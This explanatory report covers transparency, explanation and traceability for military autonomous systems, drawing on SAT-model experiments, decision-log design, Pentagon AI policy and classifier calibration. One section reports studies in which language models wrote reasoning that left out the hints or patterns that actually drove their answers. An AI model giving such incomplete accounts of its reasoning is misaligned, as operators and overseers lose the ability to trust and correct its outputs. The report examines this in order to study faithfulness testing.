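Government policies on responsible AI generally distinguish between some of these properties. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the policies call for systems that are traceable, explainable and governable, among other things. Researchers are less consistent, and some count directability as part of transparency. That hides an important difference, because a pilot may understand a fault and still be unable to correct it.

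### Where opacity comes from

A trained neural network stores what it has learned as weights, numbers that set how strongly each signal in the network affects the next. A pilot can read a rule written by a programmer, such as "turn back when fuel falls below 20 per cent", and judge whether it makes sense. But in a large network, millions of weights may contribute to the decision to turn back, and there may be no single weight that stands for fuel or for turning back. Engineers can inspect every weight and still be unable to predict how the network will behave in a new situation.

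Even a machine following a simple rule can seem mysterious when the operator cannot see its sensor data. For example, a drone may turn away from a threat that only its own sensors have detected.

An autonomous system may also make decisions too quickly for its operator to follow the reasons for them. If a drone revises its route ten times a second, it makes 600 decisions a minute, and a pilot who needs five seconds to read a reason could follow only 12 of them. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, expect future command systems to work at speeds and levels of complexity that people cannot currently handle.

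People also create opacity on purpose. A contractor may keep its code secret from customers and competitors. The data behind a warning may be classified above the operator's clearance. A drone may keep radio silence to hide its position, which also prevents its own side from seeing what it is doing.

A better display can help with some of these causes more than others. It can show sensor data the drone already has and summarise decisions that come too fast to follow one by one. It cannot release classified data, and it may explain a large neural network's reasoning only approximately.

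### The Army's transparency model

In Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, the Army Research Laboratory set out a model of what a display should tell an operator. It borrows from Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together and projects what will happen next. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model has three matching levels of information:

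- Level 1 covers what the machine is doing: its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers why: its reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities it took into account.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen: the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one before, but the levels of the SAT model are different kinds of information, so a designer can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected result.

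They do not expect transparency always to raise trust. If a display reveals that a machine is unreliable, the operator should trust it less. Besides overtrust and undertrust, they list another error, in which an operator rightly rejects a faulty plan but replaces it with one that is just as bad. Transparency may do little to prevent this, because a display that exposes a plan's flaw does not necessarily show a better plan.

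### One route recommendation at three levels

Suppose it is 13:55 and a pilot needs a photograph of a bridge by 14:30. A drone flying at 120 km/h can take an eastern route of 60 km or a northern route of 48 km. The planning software recommends the eastern one.

| Level | What the display shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Aim: photograph the bridge by 14:30. Recommendation: Drone 2, eastern route, leaving now. |
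| 2 | The northern route is 12 km shorter but passes within range of an enemy radar. Both routes avoid the no-fly zone over the town. |
| 3 | Expected arrival: 14:25, but anywhere from 14:21 to 14:33 depending on the wind. The radar report is six hours old, so the threat may have changed. |

With Level 1 alone, the pilot can check that the software has the right drone and the right bridge, but has little basis for questioning the route, except that it looks longer than necessary.

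The pilot learns about the radar from Level 2. If the pilot knows that another aircraft destroyed it an hour ago, they can tell the software to ignore the radar and send the drone north, to arrive at about 14:19. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a similar case, in which an operator has intelligence that the machine lacks and tells it to drop an unimportant constraint. The paper extends the SAT model so that information flows in both directions between operator and machine.

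Level 3 shows that the eastern route might miss the deadline. The pilot could accept that risk, ask for more time or look for a closer drone.

A hurried pilot who saw only Levels 1 and 3 would learn that the deadline was in doubt and that the radar report was old, but not that the radar was the reason for the longer route. Level 2 is most valuable to an operator who has information the machine lacks. Other operators could probably do without it.

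### Experiments with a robot and with several vehicles

The 2018 paper describes an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot. Each participant used four displays, in varying order. One showed only Level 1, and the others successively added the robot's reasons, predictions and uncertainty.

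Participants understood the robot's reasons better with all three levels than with only the first two, apparently because seeing where a decision would lead helped them grasp why the robot had made it. They also predicted its actions better. They trusted it most with all three levels, and the display accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. Workload did not differ between the displays.

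This experiment shows that people can absorb the extra information, but people who understand a robot may still rely on it wrongly. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested reliance more directly. College students managed a group of different uncrewed vehicles defending a base. In each mission, an agent offered a preferred plan and a second choice, and the student chose between them. The preferred plan was sometimes wrong. Each student completed 24 missions, eight at each of three levels of transparency.

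Students made the best decisions when they had all three levels of information. They were more likely to accept the agent's preferred plan when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Their trust in the agent also rose, but their workload and response times did not.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment, but they showed all participants the agent's reasons and added predictions and uncertainty in separate steps. Participants again made the best decisions when they had the most information, but this time they took longer to make them. In a separate experiment, Helldin and colleagues had people classify targets with a machine's help and gave them information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty.

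| Study | Trust | Correct decisions | Workload | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Rose | Rose | No increase | No increase |
| Stowers and colleagues | Rose | Rose | No increase | Longer |
| Helldin and colleagues | Rose | Rose | Rose | Longer |

People made better decisions in all three experiments but took longer in two of them. The layout may be part of the reason. Mercado and colleagues showed much of the information on the map by changing how the vehicles looked, and the rest in text and a pie chart. Stowers and colleagues moved most of it to a separate area below the map, so people had to look in two places. Their display also included more information about uncertainty, which takes time to interpret, so we can't tell from the comparison which change slowed people down.

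The agent in these base-defence missions always had a second plan ready, so rejecting its preferred plan was fairly safe if the alternative was sound. A pilot who rejects a drone's manoeuvre may have to come up with a replacement in seconds, and the students' results provide little evidence of how well pilots would do that.

### When more information brought complacency back

Wright and colleagues studied complacency, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends without checking it properly. Participants supervised a convoy of their own crewed vehicle, a drone and an uncrewed ground vehicle while looking out for targets. An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes, some of them wrong, and the researchers counted how often participants accepted the wrong ones.

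Each participant received one of three kinds of message. The simplest was only a notice that RoboLeader recommended a change. Another gave the reason, such as "Dense fog ahead". The most detailed also included the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

In the first experiment, participants had information about hazards on their current route but none about the alternative. Those who received reasons were less complacent and chose better routes than those who received only the announcement, and they reported no greater workload. But when the messages also gave the age of the information, the benefit disappeared, and participants were about as complacent as those who received no reasons.

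The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity of the extra detail. An hour-old report of fog could mean that the road was still dangerous or that the fog had lifted. For a busy participant, accepting the recommendation was easier than working out which was true. A report's age is relevant, so simply omitting it would not be a good solution. The pilot in the route example faces the same difficulty with the six-hour-old radar report.

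One remedy is for the display to interpret more of the information for the operator. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which colours showed how reliable each piece of information was, taking its age into account. Green meant fully reliable, yellow partly reliable and red poor. When the task became demanding, performance fell less among people who had this aid than among those who did not. The colours save the operator a calculation, but somebody must decide in advance how quickly a report goes out of date, and a six-hour-old report may be too old for a mobile radar but acceptable for a fixed one.

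Participants in the convoy experiment also reported less trust in RoboLeader when they received reasons alone than when they received no reasons or the fullest messages. Yet those who reported the least trust made the best decisions. Chen and colleagues would expect this with an agent that sometimes makes mistakes, so a programme should not judge a display by whether operators say they trust the machine more.

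In the second experiment, participants had hazard information about both routes. This time, RoboLeader's reasons made little difference to complacency overall, perhaps because participants could compare the routes themselves. Participants again performed worse when shown the ambiguous detail, and they decided faster, which suggests they were skipping the comparison rather than struggling with it. Those whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency did worse with RoboLeader's reasons, while those less prone to it were more resilient, so a display that helps some operators may harm others.

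### The wider evidence

van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 papers published between 2000 and the start of 2021 and found 17 experiments that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. Nine were military, and eight used the SAT model. Overall, transparency tended to help. The evidence was most promising for people who were responding to a machine's proposals or supervising it, whose awareness and performance improved without extra workload.

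Results still varied with the task, the type of machine and how well designers had integrated the new information into the main display. Two earlier reviews, each covering five experiments, had also found inconsistent results, and one found signs that the added information increased workload. Since the 2022 review included only peer-reviewed papers, it would have missed disappointing results that were published only in technical reports or not at all.

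Studies of professionals are a better guide to operators than studies of students. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 nautical navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in such work affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. Navigators often have minutes to decide how to avoid another ship, and its crew is not usually trying to cause a collision.

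The evidence that these displays improve decisions is thus stronger than the evidence on speed or on how much information they should show. The most detailed display was best in the base-defence experiments, no better than a simpler one with the squad robot, and worse with the convoy. Much of the research comes from the group that developed the SAT model, and nobody in these experiments was in danger. Independent trials with trained crews would be a better basis for deciding what to display in a cockpit.

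### Directive 3000.09

US Directive 3000.09 already requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be readily understandable to trained operators, provide feedback on the system's status and offer clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. These requirements are meant to let operators make informed decisions about the use of force.

In the SAT model, feedback on status is Level 1 information. A way to deactivate functions makes the weapon directable, even if no one understands it. These interface requirements do not by themselves call for showing the reasons for the weapon's actions or their predicted results, so a weapon could meet them and the operator could still be unable to tell why it selected a target.

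The word "trained" also matters, because an interface that an experienced crew finds easy to understand may confuse people who have learned by rote, as many Patriot crews had before 2003. Whether a weapon meets the requirement therefore depends partly on its training programme.

The Pentagon revised the 2012 directive in January 2023. In 2026, Hepworth and colleagues still treated the revision as the source of the most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon. Search's objection that the directive is too general to guide CCA operators also applies to display design.

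### A pilot under fire

One objection to transparency is that a pilot under attack has no time to read about a drone's reasoning. Research on workload supports this objection. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* explains that people perform best at moderate workload and make more errors when they have too much or too little to do. Pilots flying with CCAs already have a lot of data to follow.

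An invented example shows when the objection holds. Suppose a drone makes the right choice 70 per cent of the time and acts unless the pilot intervenes. A pilot who looks at a choice for 5 seconds raises the chance that it is right to 80 per cent. Spending 20 seconds reading the drone's reasons raises it to 90 per cent, but the pilot can then review only three choices a minute.

| Choices per minute | Correct if the pilot glances at each one | Correct if the pilot reads the reasons |
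|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 90% |
| 6 | 80% | 80% |
| 12 | 80% | 75% |

At 12 choices a minute, a pilot who reads the drone's reasons can judge only three choices, with 90 per cent accuracy, and leaves the other nine to the drone. The objection holds at that pace but not at three choices a minute, when the pilot has time to read the reasons for each one. Because the pace changes during a mission, the same pilot may need the reasons on the way to a target but only a glance once the shooting starts.

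Designers can also make the reasons quicker to understand. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed map on which the drones that could reach a target soonest have the largest icons, and those with the wrong equipment are faint. A pilot could see at once why the software did not choose the closest drone. Studies have consistently found that displays like this, which turn abstract information into shapes and colours, help people understand and predict automated systems.

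However, compressing too much information into an icon can do harm, because a pilot who misreads it is worse off than one who never saw it. One design used panels, colours and positions to combine five kinds of evidence about risk and trust in a single icon. Chen and colleagues object that it has too many combinations to remember quickly and that two very similar icons could mean different things.

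Probabilities are especially easy to misread. A rise in the chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, but it cuts the expected failures from one in 20 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges or graphics instead of single figures, and training in how to interpret them. In an air traffic experiment by Bass and colleagues, colours and symbols that showed the range of uncertainty worked better than a bare probability, even when people also saw the logic behind the figure.

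Chen and colleagues also advise showing a mission's chance of success rather than its chance of failure, because people tend to take bigger risks when they think in terms of losses. But wording that makes pilots more cautious could also lead them to reject a risky plan when it is the best one available.

A display that shows less can give the operator more work. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* notes that transparency can reduce workload by sparing people from guessing, as when a robot tells them what has gone wrong on the road ahead. A pilot who sees a drone turn for no apparent reason has to spend time wondering why, or call it back to be safe.

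The pilot can also learn much of the machine's reasoning before the fighting starts. Madison and colleagues describe two briefings through which US Army commanders learn their subordinates' reasoning in advance. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in their own words. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out the mission, including the risks and timing. Together, these briefings convey much the same information as the three levels of the SAT model. Planning software could brief a pilot in a similar way before takeoff, so that in flight the display would need to report only departures from the plan. But an enemy will try to force such departures, and the pilot would then have to take in unfamiliar reasoning at the busiest moment.

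Madison and colleagues also argue that pressing a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not acceptable human control. If a pilot has no time to understand a decision to fire, removing the reasons from the screen will not make the approval more meaningful. Commanders could instead slow the engagement, restrict what the drone may attack, or decide in advance when firing is allowed.

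Sometimes an operator needs only one fact to understand what the machine will do. When the Patriot director ordered launchers to ready in April 2003, the batteries were in automatic mode, so in Hawley's account the order caused a launch the director had not intended. A warning such as "Launchers will fire when ready" would have shown the system's current state and the expected result of the order, and taken about a second to read.

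## Explaining and tracing a decision

Patriot's designers could easily have written a warning about the launchers because they knew what each mode did. But even the designers of a trained neural network may not know why it labels a vehicle as a target, so someone has to work out an explanation before a display can show one. The explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output, although an unfaithful explanation can still sound convincing.

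### Four explanations of one target

Suppose a drone photographs a fuel lorry parked beside a wood, and its classifier labels the lorry a missile launcher. The classifier learned from pictures in which launchers usually stood near trees and lorries in the open. It gives every vehicle 5 points, then adds 60 if there are trees nearby, 20 if the vehicle carries a long cylinder and 10 if it has at least four axles. Anything above 50 counts as a launcher. The lorry has all three features and scores 95, but the trees alone determine the label, since a vehicle beside trees scores at least 65 and one in the open at most 35. This invented formula lets readers check each explanation against the true cause, though a real network would not contain one so readable.

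| Method | What the operator sees | Does it identify the trees? |
|---|---|---|
| Marking influential inputs | The trees shaded darkly, the cylinder and axles lightly | Yes |
| Fitting a simpler model | "Long cylinder, therefore launcher" | No |
| Giving the nearest alternative | "In open ground, this would be a lorry" | Yes |
| Written rationale | "A long cylinder on four axles is consistent with a launcher" | No |

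A program marks influential inputs by hiding each part of the picture in turn and recording how far the score falls. Hiding the trees lowers the score by 60 points, the cylinder by 20 and the axles by 10. The method can misreport the cause when one input can substitute for another. If a second classifier gave 95 points to anything with either trees or a cylinder, hiding just one of them would leave the score unchanged, and the display would mark neither. Testing every combination would reveal this, but a picture divided into 20 parts has more than a million combinations. The classifier may also react to the blank patch itself, which is unlike anything in its training data.

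Engineers can fit a simpler model by collecting the classifier's labels for many pictures and looking for a short rule that reproduces them. Suppose the classifier relies on trees to identify launchers, and that out of 100 pictures, 46 show both trees and a cylinder, 46 show neither and 8 show only one of the two. A rule based on the cylinder would match the classifier's labels on 92 pictures but misidentify their cause. In a treeless desert, the rule would predict that the classifier recognises launchers, but the classifier would label them all lorries. Engineers could catch the mistake by testing the classifier on pictures in which trees and cylinders vary independently.

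If a short rule matched the classifier on every input, the rule could replace it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whom Wood cites, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read, instead of relying on explanations of models they can't.

The nearest alternative is the smallest change to the picture that would reverse the label. This explanation is true of the classifier, because the program ran the classifier again on the altered picture. An operator could also act on it by moving the drone to an angle that leaves the trees out of the frame. But several changes might each reverse the label, and which one counts as the smallest depends on how designers measure size. If they count altered pixels, erasing a wood is a very large change. With a real network, the program might instead find a faint pattern of noise that reverses the label and means nothing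 to a person.

The written rationale comes from a language model that was given the picture and the label and wrote a reason to connect them. Its description of the lorry is accurate, and a human analyst might have written the same. But the language model had no access to the classifier's scoring, so the reason it gave may not be why the classifier chose that label. The rationale is the easiest of the four explanations to read, which makes the error harder to notice.

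### When a language model explains its own answer

A language model can also make the decision itself, writing out its reasoning first. This looks more promising because the same system produces both the reasoning and the answer. Researchers test whether the two are connected by changing a detail in the question that should not matter. If the answer changes and the written reasoning never mentions that detail, the reasoning has left out part of what caused the answer.

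In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern.

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

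METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, followed up the same year with harder hints. When a hint was too complicated to use without working through it, the models' written reasoning almost always showed them using it. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to how a model did a long calculation than to how it made a quick judgement. For example, a model may have to write out a comparison of fuel, distance and radar coverage for five routes, but it can recognise a launcher without writing anything, so its stated reasons for that identification deserve more suspicion.

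The models in these tests are now several generations old, so their percentages are a poor guide to current models. Testers could still use the method before fielding a system that explains its own target labels. They could erase the trees, the road or the shadows from the pictures and count how often the label changes even though the system's explanation had not mentioned what they erased.

### Whether explanations improve reliance

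Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps the operator accept good answers and reject bad ones. The evidence on whether explanations do this is mixed, and the problem appeared in one of the earliest military examples.

In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had students decide whether pictures of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own verdict. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. That explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when neither was warranted.

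Zacharias and colleagues cite this work as an example of effective transparency. The explanation did correct undertrust in a good aid, but it also caused overtrust in a poor one. It gave a general reason why the aid makes mistakes, so it did little to help people decide which verdicts were wrong. A sensible reason for mistakes may simply make people more willing to forgive them.

Bansal and colleagues reached a similar result with modern methods in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). People judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission test questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The two together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

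A trial can miss this effect. Suppose, for example, that an operator has to say whether each of 100 vehicles is hostile. There are only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong answer from the machine always gives the right one.

| Effect of the explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct when the machine is right 80 times | Correct when the machine is right 40 times |
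|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 68 | 64 |
| Makes every answer more persuasive | 85% | 55% | 77 | 61 |
| Helps tell right from wrong | 85% | 25% | 83 | 79 |

In familiar conditions, the merely persuasive explanation seems to work because it raises the score from 68 to 77, but telling people to trust the machine more would have done the same. When conditions change and the machine is usually wrong, the explanation does harm. A trial therefore has to report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, and it has to include enough machine errors to measure the second rate.

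DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, was the largest US military effort to make AI systems explainable. According to Zacharias and colleagues, it worked on explainable models, interfaces and the psychology of explanation. In a 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for people to need them. The effort of interpreting explanations could also make performance worse. In one team's work, letting users give the system advice raised trust more than explanations alone.

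Gunning and colleagues also reported that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, which seems to contradict Bansal's finding. The difference may depend on whether people can check the explanation. An operator who sees dark shading over a wood and almost none on the vehicle has reason to doubt the label, even without special knowledge. The sentence about a long cylinder on four axles gives the operator no such reason.

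### What a decision log must record

Traceability depends on records, which its main users may not see until long after the decision. If the operator approved a strike on the fuel lorry, the log might contain the following entries.

| Entry | Example | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The camera picture; infrared sensor switched off | What information the classifier had, and what it lacked |
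| Model version | Version 3.2, installed that morning | Whether an update introduced the fault |
| Result and confidence | "Missile launcher", 95 per cent | How strongly the display supported the label |
| Options rejected | "Fuel lorry"; "take a second picture" | Whether the software considered a safer course |
| Human actions | Operator viewed the picture for three seconds, then approved | How much checking the approval involved |

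With the first two entries, investigators can run the same picture through the same version of the classifier and confirm that it gives the same label. The log does not record why the classifier chose that label, but investigators can test whether the trees were the cause by erasing them from the picture and running it again. If nobody had recorded the version, they might test a newer classifier, find no fault and blame the operator.

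Different people need different parts of the log. Engineers need the picture and the version to correct the classifier. A commander or military lawyer is more likely to ask what the operator knew and whether three seconds was a reasonable time to look. Instructors can use the case to show future operators what a misleading label looks like.

The Defense Science Board thought traceability could be useful during operations as well as after incidents, provided that people and machine have adequate communications and share an understanding of the terms. One of the difficult questions its study listed was whether a "black box" audit trail would increase trust. The flight recorder is an apt comparison because it helps investigators make aircraft safer for later pilots but doesn't help the pilot during the flight.

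A complete log may still be impossible to understand, partly because of its volume. A drone that makes ten route decisions a second makes 144,000 on a four-hour flight. An investigator who spent a minute on each would need 300 eight-hour days to read them. Software can search for the important moments, but somebody has to tell it what to look for.

A single decision can be just as hard to follow. The log could record every number that passed through the network as it examined the lorry, but there might be no number that represents "trees". Such a record would be complete and unalterable, but it would not meet the Defense Science Board's requirement that it also be comprehensible.

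The British board could trace the Patriot's misclassification of the Tornado to overly broad criteria because programmers had written those criteria down. If a network had learned the criteria from examples, investigators would have had to infer them by experiment, as with the trees.

### The "traceable" principle

In February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The traceability principle requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, and requires the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation to be transparent and auditable (Department of Defense, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, 2020).

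This is broader and looser than a requirement for decision logs. A programme could document its training data thoroughly and record nothing about individual decisions. The wording also does not specify who the relevant personnel are or how much understanding is appropriate. But it does draw attention to the stage where the launcher classifier went wrong. Anyone who audited its training pictures might have noticed that the launchers nearly always stood beside trees.

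The department reaffirmed the principles in May 2021 and published six tenets for applying them, including "warfighter trust". It released a 47-page implementation plan in 2022 (FedScoop, *Pentagon unveils long-awaited plan for implementing 'responsible AI'*, 2022).

The department's priorities changed in January 2026, when Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy for what is now the Department of War (2026). His memo does not mention the 2020 principles. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment" and told the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. He also ordered a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Since the traceable principle is department policy, the board could apparently waive it.

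Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy counts "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the "blockers" to be eliminated. The memo is less direct, since its list of blockers includes testing and certification but not responsible AI, which has its own section. In that section, Hegseth rejects models with ideological "tuning" and usage policies that limit lawful military applications. He does not discuss traceability, but he asks for "interpretable results" from one of his seven priority projects, the one on deterrence.

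In the memo, Hegseth also says he wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. If the department replaces its models that quickly, the one behind a disputed decision may be out of service before an inquiry begins. To trace the decision, investigators would then need an archived copy of the model as well as its version number.

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the 2022 plan. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) says the department has adopted the ethical principles. But 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April, and the division responsible for the work had filled three of its ten posts as of February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

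The GAO also surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the 2021 tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that some projects were still in early stages. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. The survey did not show how many projects keep usable decision logs, which would be a better test of traceability.

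A department instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* quotes traceability as one of the aims. The record would help investigators find out which AI tool had written a faulty piece of code, but not why a drone had mistaken a lorry for a launcher.

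The 2020 principle therefore appears to remain a stated commitment in 2026, but with too few staff to promote it and under a strategy that puts speed first.

### Whether operators need explanations at all

In 2016, the AI researcher Yann LeCun asked, "How important is the interpretability of your taxi driver?" Passengers cannot inspect a driver's reasoning and seldom want to, because they judge the driver by whether the trip ends safely. Zacharias and colleagues quote the remark and reply in a footnote that this works until the driver takes you to the wrong airport when you are late for a flight. They also cite the computer scientist Peter Norvig's concern that designing for transparency and traceability could make a system less effective.

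Wood imagines an opaque military system that works as intended in every one of a great many test conditions and holds back whenever the target is unclear or civilians are at risk. He argues that people would have good grounds to trust it, just as they trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. He adds that if a system offers a reason for everything, users will catch some reasons that are wrong and may then trust it less than if it had offered none. Without an explanation, users at least know that they have to judge for themselves. Wood still accepts that well-designed explanations can reduce some of the risks of opaque systems.

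His argument depends on how varied the tests are, as with the agent that had patrolled only rectangular areas. Pictures of launchers on open ground would expose the launcher classifier's fault, but testers have to think of including them. An explanation that marked the trees would give them the idea. This is a strong reason to give explanations to testers, who have weeks to study them, even if operators never see any.

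The taxi comparison also leaves out how passengers can check and correct a driver without inspecting the driver's mind. They can notice a wrong turning, ask about it and tell the driver to go another way. After a crash, investigators can question the driver. People's accounts of their own reasons may be unreliable too, but passengers and driver know the same streets and usually agree on what counts as a good reason.

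The Defense Science Board argued that systems that assist with command must be able to explain and justify their recommendations "in principled terms". Its example was air operations planning, which often took several days to move from objectives to targets to a final plan. Software could revise such a plan far more quickly, and commanders would have to understand how the expected outcome depended on the data and methods used. Zacharias and colleagues likewise argued that in many applications, being able to understand and correct a decision matters more than getting the best possible one.

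Justifying a decision requires different knowledge from correcting the system that made it. A commander who approves a strike has to justify it by facts about the target, such as what the vehicle is, what it is doing and who is nearby. A second drone's close-up picture can supply those facts even if nobody understands the classifier, while a perfectly accurate account of the classifier's weights cannot. But if the classifier relies on trees in its training pictures, engineers who don't know this may try to correct it by adding thousands of new pictures with the same flaw. Explaining the model is therefore less important for justifying decisions than it first appears, and more important for correcting the system.

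The F-16's Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, so a pilot has to learn beforehand how it decides. Zacharias and colleagues cite studies of this system to support the view that people trust a machine more when they accurately understand how it makes decisions. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in Military Times that human judgement over a military AI system requires learning its operating boundaries through development, rigorous testing and training.

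The dispute will become more pressing if operators approve fewer actions in advance. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the Pentagon fielded such systems, an operator might first ask for a reason after the weapon had fired, and the answer would depend on what the system had recorded.

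## Machines that do not know their own limits

Operators need a warning before a mistake, not just a decision log that helps investigators afterward, and often only the system can give that warning in time. Both lists of barriers to trust therefore include a lack of machine self-awareness, meaning that a system cannot assess its own health, surroundings or competence. Even a fuel gauge provides a little self-awareness in this sense, which does not require consciousness.

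### Health, surroundings and competence

Health is the easiest of these to monitor, because engineers know what to measure and what the reading should be. A drone can compare its battery voltage or engine temperature with a fixed limit and alert the operator when the reading crosses it. But even simple faults can go unreported. The Tornado that a Patriot missile destroyed in 2003 had probably lost power to its IFF, and nothing in the cockpit showed it.

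Changes in the surroundings are harder to detect when an opponent causes them and tries to hide them. Jamming is fairly obvious because noise drowns out an existing signal. A false satellite-navigation signal looks like a real one, so the drone has to compare it with another source, such as an inertial unit, which calculates the drone's position from its movements. Suppose the inertial unit drifts by up to 25 metres a minute. If the two positions move 500 metres apart in a minute, the satellite signal is probably false. But if an opponent shifts the signal by only 20 metres a minute, the discrepancy stays within the normal drift, and after an hour the drone is 1.2 km off course without an alarm.

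To judge its own competence, a system has to estimate how well it will do its current task in the current conditions, because no instrument measures this. A classifier has no correct answer to check its label against, so it can only infer its chance of being right from past cases, which may not resemble the present one. A drone with a full battery, working sensors and a genuine satellite signal may still fail to recognise anything on snow-covered ground because its training pictures contained no snow.

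### How a model can be confident and wrong

An image classifier usually gives each label a confidence between 0 and 100 per cent. Suppose a classifier separates missiles from lorries by dividing an object's length by its width. In its training pictures, the ratio is about 3 for lorries and about 7 for missiles. From these pictures it has learned a score, *s* = ratio − 5, which it converts into its confidence that the object is a missile with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*)).

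| Object | Ratio | Score | Confidence in "missile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical lorry | 3 | −2 | 12% |
| Borderline case | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| Typical missile | 7 | 2 | 88% |
| Length of drainage pipe | 12 | 7 | 99.9% |

The pipe is unlike anything in the training pictures, yet it gets the highest confidence in the table. The formula measures how far an object lies from the borderline between the two labels, and the pipe lies far from it. The classifier also has no label for "neither", so it has to divide 100 per cent between missile and lorry. Real networks use far more features than one ratio, but they can fail in the same way.

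### The Air Force's target-recognition test

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program that overestimated its own accuracy. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile seen at a slant. It then had to find several missiles seen by a different sensor from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90 per cent confident. An operator who relied on that confidence would have expected about one answer in ten to be wrong, when about three in four were.

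The 90 per cent was the program's own estimate, not a measured success rate. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing an experiment with a different sensor, not a mission. His figures are rounded, and he did not explain how the testers counted a correct answer. Both the angle and the number of missiles changed, so the test cannot show which caused the failure.

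Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Defense One cites Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, who explains that a program becomes brittle when too much of its training data comes from one vantage point. Makers of self-driving cars can photograph more pedestrians, but the Air Force cannot easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side, so developers increasingly generate artificial images from real ones. These images can cover more angles and weather conditions, but only those that someone thinks to include.

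### Measuring the error in a machine's confidence

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. Of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent should be correct. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

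ECE = Σ (*n* ÷ *N*) × |*a* − *c*|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group, *N* is the total number of answers, *a* is the group's accuracy and *c* is its average confidence. The vertical bars mean that a gap counts the same whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. These invented figures describe 100 detections.

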